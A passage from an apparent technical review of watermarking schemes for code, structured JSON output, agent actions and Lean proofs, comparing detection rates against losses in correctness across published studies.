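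*Robust Zero Knowledge Verifiable Watermarking of Code LLMs with ML/Crypto Co-Design* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to choose the changes. Given a program and a 4-bit message, the network in their scheme, RoSeMary, picks a new variable name and a combination of rules, such as merging two nested conditions or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. A second network reads the message back. On three Python benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.97 and the detector caught 98% to 99% of marked programs. Its false-positive rate was 5% to 6%, close to the 1 in 16 expected if unmarked code yielded four random bits. A single function is therefore weak evidence, and reaching a z-score of 4 takes about five marked functions.

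RoSeMary's pass rates of 95.1% on HumanEval and 97.6% on MBPP count only programs that worked before marking, so the rewriting broke 2% to 5% of working code. One published example renames the function `get_closest_vowel` to `getClosestVowel` and its input `word` to `dates`. The function still finds the right vowel, but any other file that calls it by its old name crashes. In the same comparison, REMARK-LLM, a scheme for prose that rewrites text without rules to preserve behaviour, left no working programs.

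### Putting the watermark in the prompt

*PromptMark* works with models available only through an API. A key selects a green list from the letters that most often begin names in human-written Python, and the prompt asks the model to start its variable names and comments with those letters. The software then runs the tests and the watermark detector on the program. If the program fails either check, the software adds the problem to the prompt and asks again. The process takes about two rounds on average.

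With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MBPP, the detector caught 96.7% of marked programs at a false-positive rate of 1%, and with Claude Sonnet 4 on HumanEval it caught 64%. These rates are better than those of most schemes that change token probabilities. With Gemini on MBPP, marked code had a pass rate of 96.8%, compared with 64.8% for unmarked code. The feedback can't explain that gap, because a version with one attempt and a fixed letter list reached 98.3%. The unmarked runs may have failed because they lacked the marking prompt's instruction to copy the function's name from the test case. With Claude on HumanEval, the mark lowered the pass rate from 96.3% to 94.0%.

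If no attempt passes both the tests and the watermark check, the feedback loop returns the attempt with the strongest mark, even if another attempt passed the tests. The detector also counts a program as marked only if it passes its tests, so someone who finds a function in a repository would need the original tests to apply this rule.

### What each approach needs

| Scheme | To add the mark | To detect it |
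|---|---|---|
| CodeTracer | Problems with tests for training, a trained network, access to the code model's raw scores | The trained network |
| SWaRL | Problems with tests for training, permission to retrain the code model | A trained network |
| Rephrasing with Gumbel-max | Finished code, a model whose sampling the operator controls, tests for retries | The key and the model's tokenizer |
| MATRIX | Finished code, a parser, the rules and the secret table | The same parser, rules and table |
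| RoSeMary | Finished code, a trained network, a parser | A trained network |
| PromptMark | Access to any chat model, tests for each task | A parser, the letter list and the tests |

CodeTracer and SWaRL need tests only during training, so a provider can use either method on requests that don't include tests. MATRIX never needs tests, but its parser can't handle fragments with a missing bracket or an incomplete statement. PromptMark needs the least access to the model but the most information about each task.

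### What tests and rules can miss

The two ways of adding 1 to `total` are equivalent because `total` is a number. The same rule can change what a program does with a list:

```python
def add_sum(row):
    row += [sum(row)]
    return row
```

For the list 1, 2, 3, this function returns 1, 2, 3, 6 and also adds the 6 to the caller's own list. If the rule changes the second line to `row = row + [sum(row)]`, the function returns the same result but leaves the caller's list unchanged. Both versions pass a test that checks only the returned value. Python doesn't require code to state whether `row` is a number or a list, so a parser often cannot tell whether the rule is safe.

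The example Nie and colleagues use to introduce their rules has a similar gap. It replaces a loop that sets `L[i] = i` for the first `N` positions with a single statement that builds a new list. If `L` had more than `N` items, the loop keeps the extra items and the new statement drops them. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that unit tests can't guarantee the same behaviour in every edge case. Pass rates also reveal damage only in programs that worked before marking, which for StarCoder on HumanEval is 59 of 164.

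More tests catch more errors. Javidnia and colleagues' unmarked model solved 55.2% of HumanEval but only 48.8% of the more heavily tested HumanEval+. If it wrote similar programs both times, about one in nine of those that passed the standard tests was wrong. Retrying until the tests pass lets such programs through. This problem largely disappears for formal proofs, where a proof checker verifies every step. For ordinary code, watermarking software could compare the original and rewritten programs on many generated inputs, including any changes they make to the caller's data. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

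## What happens when output must fit a schema?

Tests and rewriting rules work on a finished program, but structured data can be checked while the model writes it. A schema lists the permitted fields, types and values in advance, and software can restrict the model to that list. This method, called constrained decoding, also stops a watermark from favouring a token that would break the format, though the watermark can still favour a wrong value that the schema permits.

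### How constrained decoding works

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe constrained decoding as a loop. At each step, the software:

1. works out which point in the schema the text has reached;
2. lists the tokens that could come next in a valid document (this list is the mask);
3. runs the model to get its raw scores;
4. sets the score of every token outside the list to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero;
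5. rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, samples a token and appends it.

Agents complicate this because they switch between prose and tool calls within one reply. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine that scans the prose for a tag naming a tool, then applies that tool's schema until the call is complete.

The rescaling step can change a model's answer even without a watermark. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x and limited the reply to a JSON object holding one answer. Models usually begin such a reply with words like "Ok", so the mask raised the probability of the opening brace from very low to 100%. The model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, but x is 14. It answered correctly when it had an unconstrained draft to work from. On the maths benchmark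 GSM8K, drafting first raised the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters from 15.2% to 39.0%.

Geng and colleagues found no such loss when the schema itself had a "reasoning" field before the answer. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 80.1% of GSM8K problems without constraints and between 81.6% and 83.8% with them. The mask's effect on accuracy seems to depend on whether the format lets the model write out its reasoning before the answer. Tests of watermarks on structured output should compare marked and unmarked output under the same mask, or the mask's effects will be mistaken for the watermark's.

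### How far the guarantee goes

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from real software and tried to generate a valid document for most of them with six constrained-decoding engines. The open-source engines ran with Llama-3.2-1B, and OpenAI's engine ran with OpenAI's own model. The table gives results for simple function-call schemas and for GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

| Engine | Function calls: valid output, all schemas | Function calls: valid output, accepted schemas | Hard GitHub schemas: valid output, all schemas | Hard GitHub schemas: valid output, accepted schemas |
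|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 90% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 98% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 97% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 93% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 95% | 96% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

Some engines run out of time, which explains most of the low figures for Outlines. Others accept a schema but ignore the rules they don't support. In the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar let invalid documents through in 38 of 45 categories of rules, and Guidance did so in one. OpenAI's engine rejects most complicated schemas but enforces nearly all of those it accepts. If an engine ignores a rule, a watermark can favour a token that breaks it.

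Li and colleagues ran their engine on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models call software tools, and report that every tool call had schema-valid arguments. They say the older XGrammar applies the same constraints and would do equally well. But Geng and colleagues measured 93% for XGrammar on function calls. The two groups used different schemas, so a perfect score on one set doesn't guarantee the same on another.

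However, valid calls were often wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B and no watermark, the engine raised the share of valid calls from 67.0% to 100% and the share of correct calls from 59.5% to 80.9%.

### Adding a watermark to one record

Suppose a shop uses a model to turn customers' emails into records like this one:

```json
{"status": "closed", "refund": 40, "note": "Kettle arrived cracked, money returned"}
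```

The schema allows only `open` or `closed` as the status, a whole number as the refund and any text as the note. The engine also fixes the spacing and the order of the fields. If each word, number and symbol counts as one token, the record has 28 tokens.

| Part of the record | Tokens | What the mask allows | Room for a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braces, field names and most punctuation | 18 | One token at each step | None |
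| Value of `status` | 1 | `open` or `closed` | At most one two-way choice |
| The number and the comma after it | 2 | Any digits, then the comma | Little, if the email states the amount |
| Text of the note and its closing quotation mark | 7 | Almost anything | Most of it |

At the 18 forced steps, a green-list bias can do no harm because the mask gives every wrong token a probability of zero. In the Python example, the bias raised an unlikely wrong token from 1% to about 7%. At forced steps, Guidance writes the only possible token itself without running the model, so a watermark in the sampler never affects those tokens. Skipping the model cut the median time per token on function calls from 15.4 to 6.4 milliseconds.

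Suppose that at the status field the model assigns a probability of 60% to `closed`, 30% to `open` and 10% to `resolved`, which the schema forbids. The green list contains `open` and `resolved`, and the bias strength is 2. The software can apply the mask and the bias in either order.

| Step | `closed` | `open` | `resolved` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Mask first | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
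| then bias | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| Bias first | 16.9% | 62.3% | 20.8% |
| then mask | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |

Applying the watermark's bias before or after the schema's mask gives the same result, because the bias multiplies a token's weight by a constant, the mask multiplies it by 0 or 1, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

This no longer holds for schemes that examine the probabilities before deciding what to mark. SWEET biases a token only if the entropy is above a threshold. Here the entropy is 0.90 nats before the mask and 0.64 after it, so with a threshold of 0.85 SWEET would mark the status field if it ran before the mask and skip it if it ran after. SSG sorts the tokens by score, pairs neighbours and gives the two tokens in each pair opposite colours. If `resolved` ranked second, sorting before the mask would pair it with `closed`. The two permitted values could then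 share a colour, and the bias would have no effect.

The software has to mask forbidden tokens before a keyed draw. Suppose Gumbel-max sampling gives `closed` the number 0.30, `open` 0.20 and `resolved` 0.85. Raising each to the power 1/p with the original probabilities gives scores of 0.134, 0.005 and 0.197, so the forbidden `resolved` wins and the record fails. Over many keys, this happens 10% of the time, the probability the model gave `resolved`. With masking first, the two remaining tokens score 0.164 and 0.008, and `closed` wins. SynthID-Text needs the same order, because a forbidden token could otherwise win the tournament.

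### A valid value can still be wrong

If the email shows that the shop has already returned the money, `closed` is the right status. The bias in the example made the wrong status more than twice as likely, and a schema check would not catch the error.

In structured data, the watermark can also bias a field in the same direction in every record. The green list depends on the preceding token, which here is always the quotation mark that opens the status value. With one fixed key, `open` and `closed` therefore keep the same colours in every record. If the model gave `open` a probability of one third for each email, the watermark would raise its share of the records to 79% or lower it to 6%, unless the two values had the same colour. The average share over all keys would be 38%, but the shop's records all use one key.

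SynthID-Text has a milder form of this problem. Its g-values depend on the previous four tokens, and those before the status field are also the same in every record, so a single key can skew that field across a whole database. SynthID-Text skips repeated contexts, so if one reply contains a hundred records, it marks the status field only in the first. It normally doesn't skip contexts repeated across separate replies.

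The mask protects numbers even less. Any run of digits is a valid refund, so a watermark could turn 40 into 45 or 400 unless the schema sets a maximum. The mask can also cause such errors without a watermark. In a hypothetical case from Geng and colleagues, a model is about to write "89,000", but the mask forbids the comma, so the model writes another zero and ends up with 890000.

The best evidence on exact values comes from *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, which tested whether watermarked models still copy facts correctly from a given text. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, with and without each watermark. The researchers adjusted each scheme's strength until its detector caught a chosen share of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate. The table gives the net loss of accuracy, which is the share of answers that went from right to wrong minus the share that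 went from wrong to right.

| Scheme | 50% of marked texts detected | 90% detected | 98% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2.1% | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| SWEET | 2.3% | 15.0% | 23.1% |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| SynthID-style | 0.5% | 2.7% | 4.8% |

Under the green list, numbers and dates suffered most. In one example, the passage gave a patient's blood sugar as 145–162, with a peak of 210 and a low of 78. The watermarked answer gave 145–160, a peak of 200–210 and a low of about 73. The altered values would still fit a schema that asked for numbers. A distortion-free scheme should cause no loss on average over many keys, so the smaller losses in the last two rows may come from particular keys or from the settings needed to reach the detection target.

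These figures come from prose answers, so they don't carry over directly to JSON. Part of the damage came from changes to earlier words. A watermark might change "meeting" to "session", and the model would then attend less to the source and be more likely to get the date wrong. In a record, the field names are fixed, so this drift should matter less for values that come before any free text, though a bias on the digits themselves would still do harm.

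The study also tested leaving the bias off tokens that state facts from the source, which cut the green list's loss at 90% detection from 12.9% to 2.4%. In prose, the software had to search the passage for names, dates and numbers to find those tokens. The remedy suits structured data well because a JSON schema already shows which fields hold numbers or fixed options, so a provider could confine the watermark to free text such as the note. In the example, that would leave at most seven tokens to carry the watermark.

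### What a detector gets wrong without the schema

The schema, like the prompt, is part of the request, and someone who finds a record in a database often has neither. Without the schema, an ordinary green-list detector counts all 28 tokens, including the 18 forced ones. Even if each of the other ten were a choice between two equally likely tokens, the detector would need about 31 such records to reach an average z-score of 4 at a bias of 2. A detector that skipped the forced tokens would need about 11.

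Repetition can also make unmarked data look watermarked. The forced tokens have the same colours in every record. Suppose 12 of the 18 are green, which would occur with more than one key in ten. A detector that counts them again in every record would give 31 unmarked records an average z-score of about 6. Counting each repeated pair of tokens once prevents the false alarm, but the status field then adds almost no evidence after both values have appeared. Detectors for Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text face the same problem, because a token repeated in the same context gets the same key value each time.

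Entropy-aware detectors also misjudge which tokens the model was free to choose, because they run the model without the mask. If the unconstrained model gives the opening brace a probability of 5% and spreads the rest over words such as "Here", the position has high entropy and the detector treats the forced brace as a choice. BRWD, which compares each token's probability with and without the watermark, should give a forced token a score of 0. Without the schema, and with a bias of 2, it would give the brace +1.7 if the brace is green and the other words are red, and −2.0 if the colours are reversed. Neither score is evidence of whether the text is watermarked.

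A finished record reveals part of its schema, so a detector can parse the JSON and skip the punctuation, field names and numbers without the original request. But the record doesn't show that `closed` was one of two allowed values while the note was free text.

### What published tests cover

Nobody appears to have published a test of how a token watermark affects schema compliance or the accuracy of tool calls. Providers have little legal reason to run one, since the European marking duty doesn't cover output that passes only between machines. The SeqMark paper refers to constrained generation in its title, but none of its tests used a schema.

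Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, a short one, in *AgentMark*. They applied SynthID-Text to an agent solving tasks in ToolBench, a benchmark built on thousands of real programming interfaces. They report that the agent performed as well as it did without the watermark and that the detector recognised 96.6% of its output. But performance on a whole task doesn't show whether the watermark changed the arguments of a call, and the detector may have found most of its signal in the agent's prose.

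AgentMark puts the watermark in the agent's choice of action instead of its tokens, partly because tool logs discard most tokens. If an agent writes that Alice bookmarked a post with a certain tag, the log may keep only the actions "bookmark" and "tag". An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, cite a survey in which 82.8% of 29 commercial agent platforms showed outsiders only the final actions. They also argue that a token bias mostly affects how a tool call is written, not which tool the agent picks. That is less true under a schema, because two tool names often differ in their first token, and a bias at that point changes the decision, as it did with `open` and `closed`.

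AgentMark first asks the model to list its possible actions with a probability for each. In the paper's example, a ticket-booking agent gives Search 40%, Book 25%, Pay 15%, Check-in 12% and Modify 8%. The software turns this list into groups whose members are equally likely:

| Group | Chance of choosing the group | Chance it gives each member |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 15% | 15% |
| Search, Book | 20% | 10% |
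| Search, Book, Pay | 9% | 3% |
| Search, Book, Pay, Check-in | 16% | 4% |
| All five | 40% | 8% |

The key selects a group, and scrambled bits of a hidden message select an action within it. The last column adds up to 40% for Search, its original probability, and the other actions also keep theirs. This guarantee covers the probabilities the model wrote down, which may differ from how it would have acted if it hadn't been asked for them.

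On ToolBench, AgentMark embedded only 4.9 bits per task, so a 128-bit identifier would take about 26 tasks. To read the embedded bits, the verifier must reconstruct each decision's context and probabilities from the log. When Huang and colleagues reworded the log's observations without changing their meaning, only 17% of the steps still gave the right bits.

TRACE, the source of the entropy bound for Gumbel-max, uses that sampling rule to choose from the list of available actions. Gao and colleagues designed it so that a provider can recognise its own agent even if a reseller edits the logs to hide the agent's origin. They therefore added a second watermark. The software adds a redundant entry to the log after about half of the decisions, which the key selects. This watermark survives rewording, which doesn't change the number of entries, and the one in the actions survives the deletion of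 entries. On ToolBench, deleting 70% of the observations lowered the score for the action watermark from 11.3 to 4.1, which is still detectable.

TRACE's detector must know which actions were available at each step, just as a JSON detector would need the schema. It skips steps with only one option. ToolBench tasks had about 1.4 usable decisions each, too few to identify the agent from one task. When tasks were pooled in groups of ten, the detector caught every marked group at a 1% false-positive rate. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores with 23 to 25 steps per task, a single task was enough 85% to 94% of the time.

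Both groups compared their schemes with a green list of actions that used a bias of 2. The table gives the share of tasks the agents completed. The studies used different set-ups, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Benchmark and study | Unmarked | Green list | AgentMark | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar settings: Huang and colleagues | 89.5% | 78.8% | 89.3% | – |
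| ALFWorld, familiar settings: Gao and colleagues | 82.4% | 74.3% | 84.0% | 83.6% |
| ALFWorld, new settings: Huang and colleagues | 96.8% | 94.5% | 97.5% | – |
| ALFWorld, new settings: Gao and colleagues | 81.3% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 81.1% |
| ToolBench: Huang and colleagues | 59.9% | 58.5% | 59.7% | – |
| ToolBench: Gao and colleagues | 77.2% | 77.6% | 78.9% | 76.6% |

TRACE beat the green list by 9.3 points on ALFWorld, well outside the variation of about 3 points between runs, and the other study found a similar gap for AgentMark. The green list did little or no harm on ToolBench, where tasks involve only a few decisions.

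The ALFWorld losses come closest to measuring the status-field problem. The green list was limited to actions that the simulation allowed, much as a mask allows only valid tokens. In familiar settings, the agent's task completion rate was still 8 to 11 points lower with the watermark than without it, because the agent took permitted actions that were wrong for the task.

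## What can be said about formal proofs?

A formal proof that passes its checker proves the stated theorem, whereas a tool call that fits its schema can still be wrong. A watermark can therefore make a model's attempts at a proof fail more often, but it can't make the checker accept a faulty one. Nobody appears to have published a test of a watermark on proofs in the language Lean, or on miniF2F, a common benchmark of formally stated competition problems. It is less certain whether tests exist for Isabelle or Dafny, two other languages with machine-checked proofs. The claims about proofs below are therefore inferred from how Lean works, with support from measurements on informal mathematics.

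### What Lean checks

Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. Jana, Kale and colleagues (2025) explain in *ProofBridge* that it treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type. People and models usually write tactics rather than the term itself. Tactics are commands that split the current goal into simpler goals or close it. Lean builds the term from the tactics, and a small program called the kernel checks that the term has the right type.

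In the next example, the user supplies the first line, which states that the sum of two squares is never negative, and the model writes the other three. The theorems `sq_nonneg` and `add_nonneg` come from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

```lean
theorem sum_sq_nonneg (x y : ℝ) : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 := by
  have hx : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 := sq_nonneg x
  have hy : 0 ≤ y ^ 2 := sq_nonneg y
  exact add_nonneg hx hy
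```

The two `have` lines prove that neither square is negative, and the last line combines the results.

| Part of the proof | Lean would also accept | Lean would reject |
|---|---|---|
| `have`, first line | `positivity`, which proves the whole theorem at once | `rfl`, which works only if both sides are the same |
| `hx`, where it first appears | `h1`, `hsq` or almost any other name | A reserved word such as `if` |
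| The two `have` lines | The same lines in the opposite order | The `exact` line first, because `hx` and `hy` don't exist yet |
| `sq_nonneg`, first line | `by positivity` | `sq_nonnegative`, which isn't in the library |
| `x`, after `sq_nonneg` | `_`, which leaves Lean to fill in the term | `y`, which proves the wrong inequality |
| `exact add_nonneg hx hy` | `linarith`, which combines known inequalities | `exact add_nonneg hy hx`, which has the parts in the wrong order |

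The model's three lines have 29 tokens, counted as for the Python function, with a real choice at about four of them: `have`, `hx`, the first `sq_nonneg` and `exact`. The second `have` line mostly follows the pattern of the first. Four choices between two equally likely options give 4 bits of entropy, far below the roughly 15 bits that a reliable distortion-free watermark needs. A particular model might be uncertain at other points.

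Some of that extra uncertainty would be dangerous. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors in proofs that Lean had rejected into groups that included invented theorem names, failed tactics, unproved goals and type mismatches, such as an integer where Lean expected a natural number. A model may be unsure whether it needs Mathlib's `add_le_add_left` or `add_le_add_right`, although usually only one fits the goal. An entropy threshold can't distinguish this choice from a free choice of hypothesis name.

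Anthropic does not mention formal proofs in its post on Claude's watermark, and its assurance about exact outputs doesn't cover cases where the model's probability is spread over several lemmas.

### How a checker turns errors into extra attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a prover needs 1/p attempts on average. A fall in the success rate from 20% to 15% raises the average from 5 attempts to 6.7, so the prover needs a third more computing time for the same theorem. About four choices between a right lemma with probability 70% and a wrong one with probability 30% would cause that fall under a green list with a bias of 2.

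Provers usually work with a fixed number of attempts, and the harm from a watermark then depends on how hard the theorem is. The table compares an easy and a hard theorem when the watermark removes a quarter of the successful attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Easy theorem, unmarked (20%) | Easy, marked (15%) | Hard theorem, unmarked (2%) | Hard, marked (1.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% | 2% | 1.5% |
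| 2 | 36% | 28% | 4% | 3% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 48% | 38% |

With 32 attempts per theorem, a common number in published tests, watermarking barely reduces the chance of proving the easy theorems but lowers the chance of proving the hard one by nearly ten percentage points. A benchmark with many easy problems would hide most of this loss.

Lean's checker verifies the proof, but Jana and colleagues point out that it can't verify that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. If the model writes the statement too, a watermark could favour natural numbers over integers. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, so the model might prove a different theorem and Lean would accept it. Lean also lets a user leave a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a simple safeguard, which is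 to search the text for such words before running the checker.

The checks on Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 show how to prevent a watermark from changing the statement being proved. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers took the statement from Mathlib, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

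A checker would also make it safer to add a watermark after the proof is finished. Software could use a key to rename hypotheses, swap independent lines or replace `exact add_nonneg hx hy` with `linarith`, and then run Lean again. If Lean rejected the result, the software could keep the original. With five names to choose from for each of the two hypotheses, and two options each for the line order, the last line and each use of `sq_nonneg`, the example has 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 versions. That is about 8.6 bits, still too few for a reliable mark on a single short proof.

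### How one key makes attempts alike

The retry calculation assumes that attempts are independent. A fixed key breaks this assumption even under a distortion-free watermark, which protects only single responses.

With Gumbel-max sampling, all attempts at a theorem therefore begin identically. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *SOLO* that the responses stay identical until a run of tokens recurs within the response and the sampler switches to ordinary randomness.

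If the key depends on the last four tokens, only one run recurs in the example proof, `^ 2 := sq_nonneg`, and only one token can follow it. With this key, every attempt would produce the same proof. For theorems with a 20% chance of success per attempt, 32 identical attempts would solve 20%, while 32 independent attempts would solve 99.9%.

Longer responses do diverge, but whenever two of them contain the same four tokens in a row, the random numbers for the next token are the same, whatever came before. Guo and colleagues call these shared stretches template funnels. A typical one is the phrase "The answer is". In Lean, the end of the theorem statement and `:= by` could act as a funnel just before the first tactic, which commits the proof to a strategy. Different reasoning beforehand would change the probabilities at that point but not the random numbers.

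Guo and colleagues measured the effect using the Gumbel-max watermark built into vLLM, open-source software for running language models. With the default settings, ten responses to the same trivia question were identical for 99.9% of questions, compared with 36% without a watermark. On GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning, the ten responses were identical for only 8% of problems.

In their wider tests, the measure closest to a prover's success rate is pass@10, the share of problems for which at least one of ten responses is right. Watermarking with one fixed key lowered it by 8.2 percentage points on average across five models and three benchmarks of mathematics and trivia, and by up to 21.9 points in a single test.

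### What it costs to restore variety

According to *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, a distortion-free scheme keeps its guarantee across responses if the sampler never uses the same key value twice. One way to ensure this is to give each attempt its own key. The detector must then test every key, as it does for retried rewrites of code. With ten keys, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% raises the threshold from z = 2.33 to z = 3.09.

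Another way is to extend the list of used contexts, which SynthID-Text keeps for each response, to all the attempts in a request. The detector then needs only one key, but fewer tokens carry the watermark, only 53% in one GSM8K test. SOLO, the paper's own scheme, raised the share to 68% by combining the last two tokens with two from further back, which makes contexts more distinctive.

Other schemes only reduce the overlap. GumbelSoft adds a random draw after the keyed step. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar change to let users generate several responses and keep the best. This change distorts the probabilities. In a choice between two tokens, it can raise the less likely token's probability by up to about 8 percentage points. *TextSeal* (2026) switches at random between two keys. If it uses the second key 10% of the time, as in vLLM's default,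 two attempts share a key at 82% of the positions where their contexts match.

The next table shows average changes in pass@10 over all of Guo and colleagues' tests. The detection rates are for Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K answers in JSON format, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Scheme | Change in pass@10, in points | Marked responses detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, one fixed key | −8.2 | 51.6% |
| SynthID-Text, one fixed key | −4.4 | 42.1% |
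| GumbelSoft, more random setting | −1.9 | 53.5% |
| Random key from a pool of 16 | −0.6 | 29.1% |
| Different key for each response | 0.0 | 33.1% |
| Shared list of used contexts | +0.1 | 28.6% |
| SOLO | +0.2 | 37.1% |

The schemes that fully restored variety detected 55% to 72% as many responses as the fixed key did. SynthID-Text loses less variety than Gumbel-max because it still draws its candidates at random.

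The guarantees for the last two schemes cover only responses to a single request. A prover that sends 32 separate requests, or reads Lean's error message and tries again, could get the same random numbers each time. Adding a random string to the prompt doesn't solve this, because the key depends on the response. Doing so reduced the share of trivia questions with ten identical answers only from 100% to 81%. Anthropic has not said whether Claude's watermark varies between responses to the same prompt.

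Guo and colleagues did not test formal proofs or code that the user selects by running it. Provers often make more than ten attempts at a proof, so the loss could be larger for them, although long and varied reasoning before each attempt would reduce it.

### The nearest measurements: informal mathematics

*Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonMark, a scheme for models that reason before they answer. It watermarks only the final answer. ReasonMark picks out important words from the reasoning and combines them into a vector that represents its main theme. It then adds a bias of 1.5 to each green token, plus up to 3 more depending on how close the token's meaning is to that theme. The detector uses the ordinary green-list count and needs neither the reasoning nor the prompt.

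The tests included GSM8K and problems from AIME, a harder school competition. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B.

| Scheme | AIME accuracy | AIME AUROC | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 70.0% | – | 94.0% | – |
| Green list | 69.2% | 0.982 | 93.0% | 0.941 |
| SWEET | 66.0% | 0.999 | 93.7% | 0.925 |
| EWD | 69.5% | 0.999 | 93.7% | 0.958 |
| SynthID-Text | 52.3% | 0.831 | 90.5% | 0.742 |
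| ReasonMark | 69.9% | 0.9995 | 94.0% | 0.959 |

ReasonMark's accuracy was within 0.2 points of the unmarked model's on both benchmarks. Its lead over EWD was only about 0.3 points, which could be due to chance, since EWD and the green list mark text in the same way and their accuracy still differs by up to 0.7 points. SynthID-Text lost almost 18 points on AIME, far more than in other tests. That doesn't fit a distortion-free scheme, so the test may have used the version of the tournament that distorts the probabilities.

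These results probably make watermarking look easier than it would be for proofs. The watermarked answers are explanations in ordinary language, in which many words could be swapped for others, and only the final result counts towards accuracy. The same is true of the GSM8K tests of SSG, which helped detectors catch at least 89% of watermarked solutions. A Lean proof, by contrast, fails if a single step is wrong.

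ReasonMark would also work poorly for a prover, because it watermarks the final answer and not the reasoning. The prover's informal reasoning has the most room for a watermark. Its final answer is the Lean proof, where the model has few free choices and the wrong lemma can ruin an attempt.

### Very long proofs

Length can make up for low entropy. Detecting a Gumbel-max watermark takes about 6,900 tokens when every token is a 99/1 choice, and a large formal proof is far longer than that. Alpöge's library has 17 million lines. At ten tokens per line, a similar library written entirely by a watermarked model would have 170 million tokens, so an average entropy of about a thousandth of a bit per token would be enough for detection.

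Lean files repeat many phrases, though, and a well-designed detector counts each one only once. If nine tenths of the tokens followed runs that had already appeared, the average needed from the rest would rise, but still only to about three thousandths of a bit.

The provider would also have to set the detection threshold by scoring unmarked Lean code with its own key. In Guo and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, unmarked responses that shared stock phrases also shared the key values for those phrases, so their scores tended to be high or low together. A threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked responses flagged between 0.28% and 6.68%, depending on the scheme, format and key.

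## How far can the published comparisons be trusted?

Thresholds that miss their target are only one reason to read published detection figures with care. Most papers that propose a watermark for code include a table in which the new scheme comes first. Each result may be right for the conditions under which it was measured, but those conditions differ too much to rank the schemes from these results.

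### The main schemes side by side

The table gives one main result for each scheme. Every detector needs the key or its equivalent, and the last column lists what else it needs.

| Scheme and source | Model | Benchmark | pass@1, unmarked | pass@1, marked | Detection | False-positive rate | Detector also needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, Lee and colleagues | StarCoder | HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40.2% caught | Under 5% | Nothing |
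| SWEET, Lee and colleagues | StarCoder | HumanEval | 33.4% | 32.6% | 83.5% caught | Under 5% | Model, ideally the prompt |
| Invisible Entropy, Gu and colleagues | StarCoder | HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.4% | 78.7% caught | Under 5% | Small trained network |
| EWD with SSG, Gu, Du and Grundy | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HumanEval | 31.8% | 27.8% | 50.6% caught | 1% | Model and prompt |
| STONE, Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HumanEval+ | 59.5% | 58.7% | AUROC 0.777 | – | List of syntax tokens |
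| Code Acrostic, Lin and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | HumanEval | 53.1% | 51.2% | AUROC 0.772 | – | Cue list |
| CodeTracer, Guo and colleagues | OpenCoder-1.5B | HumanEval | 65.4% | 62.7% | 32.3% caught | 5% | Small trained network |
| SynMark, Xu and colleagues | CodeLlama-7B | HumanEval | 22.0% | 19.7% | 88.5% of message bits | – | Small trained network |
| SeqMark, Le and colleagues | CodeLlama-7B | MBPP | 33.8% | 33.6% | 86.0% caught | 27% | Model, prompt and samples |
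| MATRIX, Nie and colleagues | GPT-4 | HumanEval | 82.3% | 82.3% | 99.2% caught, averaged over several tests | About 3% | Parser and rules |
| *PromptMark* | Claude Sonnet 4 | HumanEval | 96.3% | 94.0% | 64% caught | 1% | Parser and tests |
| SynthID-Text, Nemecek and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | HumanEval and MBPP | 61.4% | 61.8% | AUROC 0.55 | – | Nothing |
| SynthID-Text, Nemecek and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | HumanEval and MBPP | 63.8% | 60.7% | AUROC 0.57 | – | Nothing |

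The detection column mixes different measures. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and gets 50% of message bits right, but it flags marked programs only as often as unmarked ones. *PromptMark* counts a program as caught only if it also passes its tests.

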